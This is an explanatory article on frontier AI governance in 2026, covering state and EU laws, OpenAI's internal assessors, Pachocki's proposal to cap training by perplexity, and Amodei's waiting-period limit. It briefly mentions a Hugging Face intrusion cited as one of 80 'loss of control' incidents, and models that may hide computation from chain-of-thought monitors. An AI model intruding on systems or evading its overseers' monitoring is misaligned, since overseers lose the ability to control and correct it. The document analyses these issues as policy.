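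OpenAI has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. According to the newer document, the Preparedness Framework goes beyond legal requirements in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. If the newer document is the one that California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework might not be enforceable under that law.

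New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act sets no thresholds for skill at biology or hacking. A voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail. Signatories agree to define risk tiers, decide in advance which are acceptable, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies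 with the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance and, since August 2026, has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European rules could therefore give a company a much stronger financial reason to take its own thresholds seriously, if officials are willing to question its judgement of what is acceptable.

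Public authorities have begun to act, though not necessarily because a model reached a threshold. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". His complaint, like the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, was about how models behaved and how well the company managed them.

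That month OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its work from the inside. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

These assessors could check the judgements about residual risk that outsiders now have to take on trust, but only if they have enough access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal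 messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The restriction on conversations matters because an employee may know of a danger that no document mentions. An employee who doubts that Astra's successor is safe to release may also not want their employer to know that they plan to say so.

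## Could all developers share one measured threshold?

Each company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and grades its own results, so a careful developer can fall behind one with laxer rules. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

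A shared limit would reduce the disadvantage of stopping, because every developer would have to stop at the same point. The limit must be based on something that all developers can measure in the same way and that outsiders can check. Scores on ordinary tests are poorly suited to this, because models reach near-maximum scores within a year or two and each company runs the tests with different tools and prompts.

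### Training compute

Lawmakers have so far relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53.

A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly

C = 6 × W × D

where W is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European figure.

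Outsiders can check the claim against a company's hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 289 days to reach 10^26. If a developer reported a small training run but had kept a huge data centre busy for most of a year, outsiders would have reason to question the report.

Compute is a weak measure because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in a little over two years. It would then be well below California's figure, although it could do just as much harm. Lawmakers could lower the figure every year, but they would have to know how fast efficiency was improving, which companies treat as a trade secret.

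This is already a practical problem, since faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, in METR's assessment. Tenobrus, who works at METR, thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute because efficiency gains seem to account for so much of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

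### How perplexity works

Compute measures the effort that goes into training, while perplexity measures part of the result. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The number inside the outer brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss. Lower values mean better predictions.

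Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, which average −1.39. The log-perplexity is therefore 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for a log-perplexity of 0.61 and a perplexity of 1.84.

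Small differences in log-perplexity compound over a longer text. If one model has a log-perplexity of 0.91 and another has 0.76, the second gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3.3 million times as high.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure in the OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also released figures that AI companies normally keep secret. They come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of its models' training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

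| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual next token | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
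| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | More transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

The middle column is a conversion of his figures, assuming that he used natural logarithms.

Pachocki bases his case on the view that a model's hidden abilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In his view, later training and prompting draw these abilities out. Tests of particular skills go out of date, since a modern test would reveal little about GPT-2, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, throughout.

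He also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, and important results suddenly came one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply however models improved, so nobody would have to work out how much of the research AI had done.

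Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go past it until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has explained that this method may need a successor because he expects advanced models to do more of their computation without writing it down.

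Unlike testing an existing model, as OpenAI did with Astra, this scheme could let developers apply a limit before they had built the dangerous model, because they measure log-perplexity continually during pretraining and can usually forecast its final value from smaller runs.

But Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it. These gaps matter as much as the choice of measure. If companies can decide for themselves when monitoring is good enough, the agreement would have the same weakness as their existing rules on residual risk.

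### Comparing one company's score with another's

Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. One reason is that companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity.

Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 200. The first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second's into 200, so their log-perplexities are 200/250 = 0.8 and 200/200 = 1.0. If developers had to stop when log-perplexity fell below 0.9, the first would have to stop and the second could continue, although their models did equally well.

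Dividing by characters solves this problem, because both models score 0.2 per character. OpenAI may need this correction even to compare its own models, because it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph does not account for the change.

Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model trained on code in OpenAI's style will probably predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model from Google. Code is also a narrow sample of what models can do. Pachocki admits that it is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. He says he published the scores on code because OpenAI relies on them most.

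Developers could instead test their models on a common set of texts. The texts would have to be new, since a model that had seen them in training would predict them too well, and secret, so that nobody could train on them. An independent body could write or collect new texts every few months and run the test itself. This should be feasible, but the body would need access to models that companies have not released. For models with published weights, anyone who had the texts could calculate the score.

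Pachocki believes that developers can find ways to compare their models if they agree to be open. Mowshowitz suggests an easier first step, in which each company publishes the scores of its own successive models. This would show how fast each company was improving, even if nobody could yet compare levels between companies.

### Ability that perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Perplexity also misses other gains after pretraining, such as better tools. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level on OpenAI's own graph, although nearly three years separate them. In his reading, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

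A limit just below GPT-4's value would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2 but stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 with a better score. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are close together on the graph, but GPT-5.5 passed most of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete when GPT-4.5 came out. Two models on the same side of a perplexity limit can evidently differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

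This is the most serious objection to using perplexity alone as a threshold. It is a weaker objection to Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes "other measurements". Developers might, for example, agree to stop when a model passes either a perplexity limit or a limit on cyber tasks. The perplexity limit would warn of abilities nobody had thought to test, and the cyber limit would catch a model like GPT-5.5, whose ability came mostly from later training. Models would still saturate the cyber tasks, so developers would have to keep replacing them.

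According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers raised a different objection, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a mathematical paper from January 2026, explains that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as how often it is right, so a more accurate model can have a worse score.

Suppose a text has ten points at which only two tokens are possible. One model gives the correct token a probability of 90% nine times and 0.1% once. Another gives it 60% eight times and 40% twice. If the more probable token counts as the model's guess, the first model is right nine times and the second eight. But the first has a higher log-perplexity, 0.79 compared with 0.59, because it gave the correct token such a low probability in its one mistake.

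The gap between perplexity and accuracy would also let a developer cheat. A developer close to a limit would benefit from a bad score, and could get one by making all its model's predictions less confident without changing which token the model ranked first. The perplexity would rise, but the model would be as useful as before. An assessor with full access could detect this by rescaling the probabilities to find the lowest perplexity the model can reach.

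### Where to put the limit

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, made this point when OpenAI published its figures, and Pachocki had already conceded it in his post. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an earlier online discussion, a commenter imagines a researcher who can predict future perplexity and the cost of each improvement, but not which abilities each improvement would bring.

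A perplexity limit therefore can't be derived from threat modelling, as Google's Critical Capability Levels are, because nobody knows whether designing a new virus becomes possible at 0.72 or 0.65. Pachocki sees this uncertainty as a reason for the limit, since developers may not be testing for the next dangerous ability. That is a fair argument for stopping somewhere and looking carefully, but it gives little guidance on where. His window of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from one company's models.

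Even the shape of the trend is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects it may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out data is small.

The lowest achievable score is also unknown. No model could predict every token with certainty, because people make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. Pachocki expects small reductions in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach this floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 of the remaining 0.16, or 38% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only 13%. If successive limits are equally spaced, each step could therefore allow a larger jump in ability than the last.

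Human performance doesn't help in choosing a value. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with models in two experiments, one on guessing the next token and one on perplexity. In both, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was much too weak to cause serious alarm. Models had passed the human level on this measure long before they could do most skilled work. The measure also has no equivalent to the percentiles of professionals that other definitions use.

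Human writing could provide another kind of reference point. Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, describes a judge who reads a text one token at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough to say whether a person or a machine wrote it. If an ideal judge knew the true probabilities of human text, each token would add evidence equal, on average, to the difference between the model's log-perplexity and the floor. With a difference of 0.1 per token, the judge would need about 46 tokens of human text to reach odds of 100 to one, and with a difference of 0.01, about 460. Perplexity could then be expressed as the amount of text a judge needs to tell a model from a person, but the calculation requires the floor, which is unknown. Perplexity also measures how well a model imitates writing, which may have little to do with whether it can break into a bank.

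### Limits relative to people

OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman, Brockman and the company. According to the Free Press Journal's summary, its first principle is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second principle is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive capability threshold.

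OpenAI gave no number for how far AI may exceed people. It called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and the most promising basis for the thresholds, if developers use it alongside other evaluations. It also said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

The first principle sets a limit relative to people, but perplexity is a poor yardstick for it because people score worse on perplexity than a small model from 2020. A rule that AI may be no more than twice as good as people at prediction would either have banned chatbots years ago or be meaningless. OpenAI could make the principle measurable with a different comparison, such as whether experts can still follow and check a model's work. That would be close to OpenAI's criterion about monitoring, and might make a separate limit relative to people unnecessary.

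### Amodei's limit on speed

Earlier that day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for federal law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they include risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory testing, and independent assessors inside companies. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

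Amodei proposes a shared limit based on time instead of capability. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, compared with about six for a 60-day wait and 26 for a 14-day wait.

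An inspector can check a waiting period by counting days, without solving the problems of tokenizers and datasets. But someone still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and Anthropic currently makes both decisions itself. A waiting period also lets ability keep growing even if monitoring never improves. If ability doubled with each of four generations in a year, it would grow 16-fold. Pachocki's limit, by contrast, would hold until developers reached the milestone.

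Outsiders can't yet verify Anthropic's restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is more likely to be real. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports testing and audits but worries that companies could satisfy such rules on paper. Assessors inside the companies could check both start dates and perplexity scores if they had the access that Amodei and Altman have promised.

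### Will other companies join?

Independent researchers mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its figures, even those who doubted that perplexity was the right measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around", and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, said OpenAI had revealed more than Anthropic. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He noted that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability but had not named a specific alternative. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains comparable scores.

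OpenAI's rivals have not adopted the limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no reports of any developer agreeing to it. Chief executives have supported slower progress in general terms, which is easier than endorsing a number that might stop their own next model. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, for example, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September.

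Competition law may also be an obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaching it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman thought that companies could begin without an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He is probably right about publishing scores, which each company can do alone, and OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its own. An agreement to stop training at 0.70 would be a bigger legal risk, and without government backing, the companies that signed it could not restrain a developer that refused.
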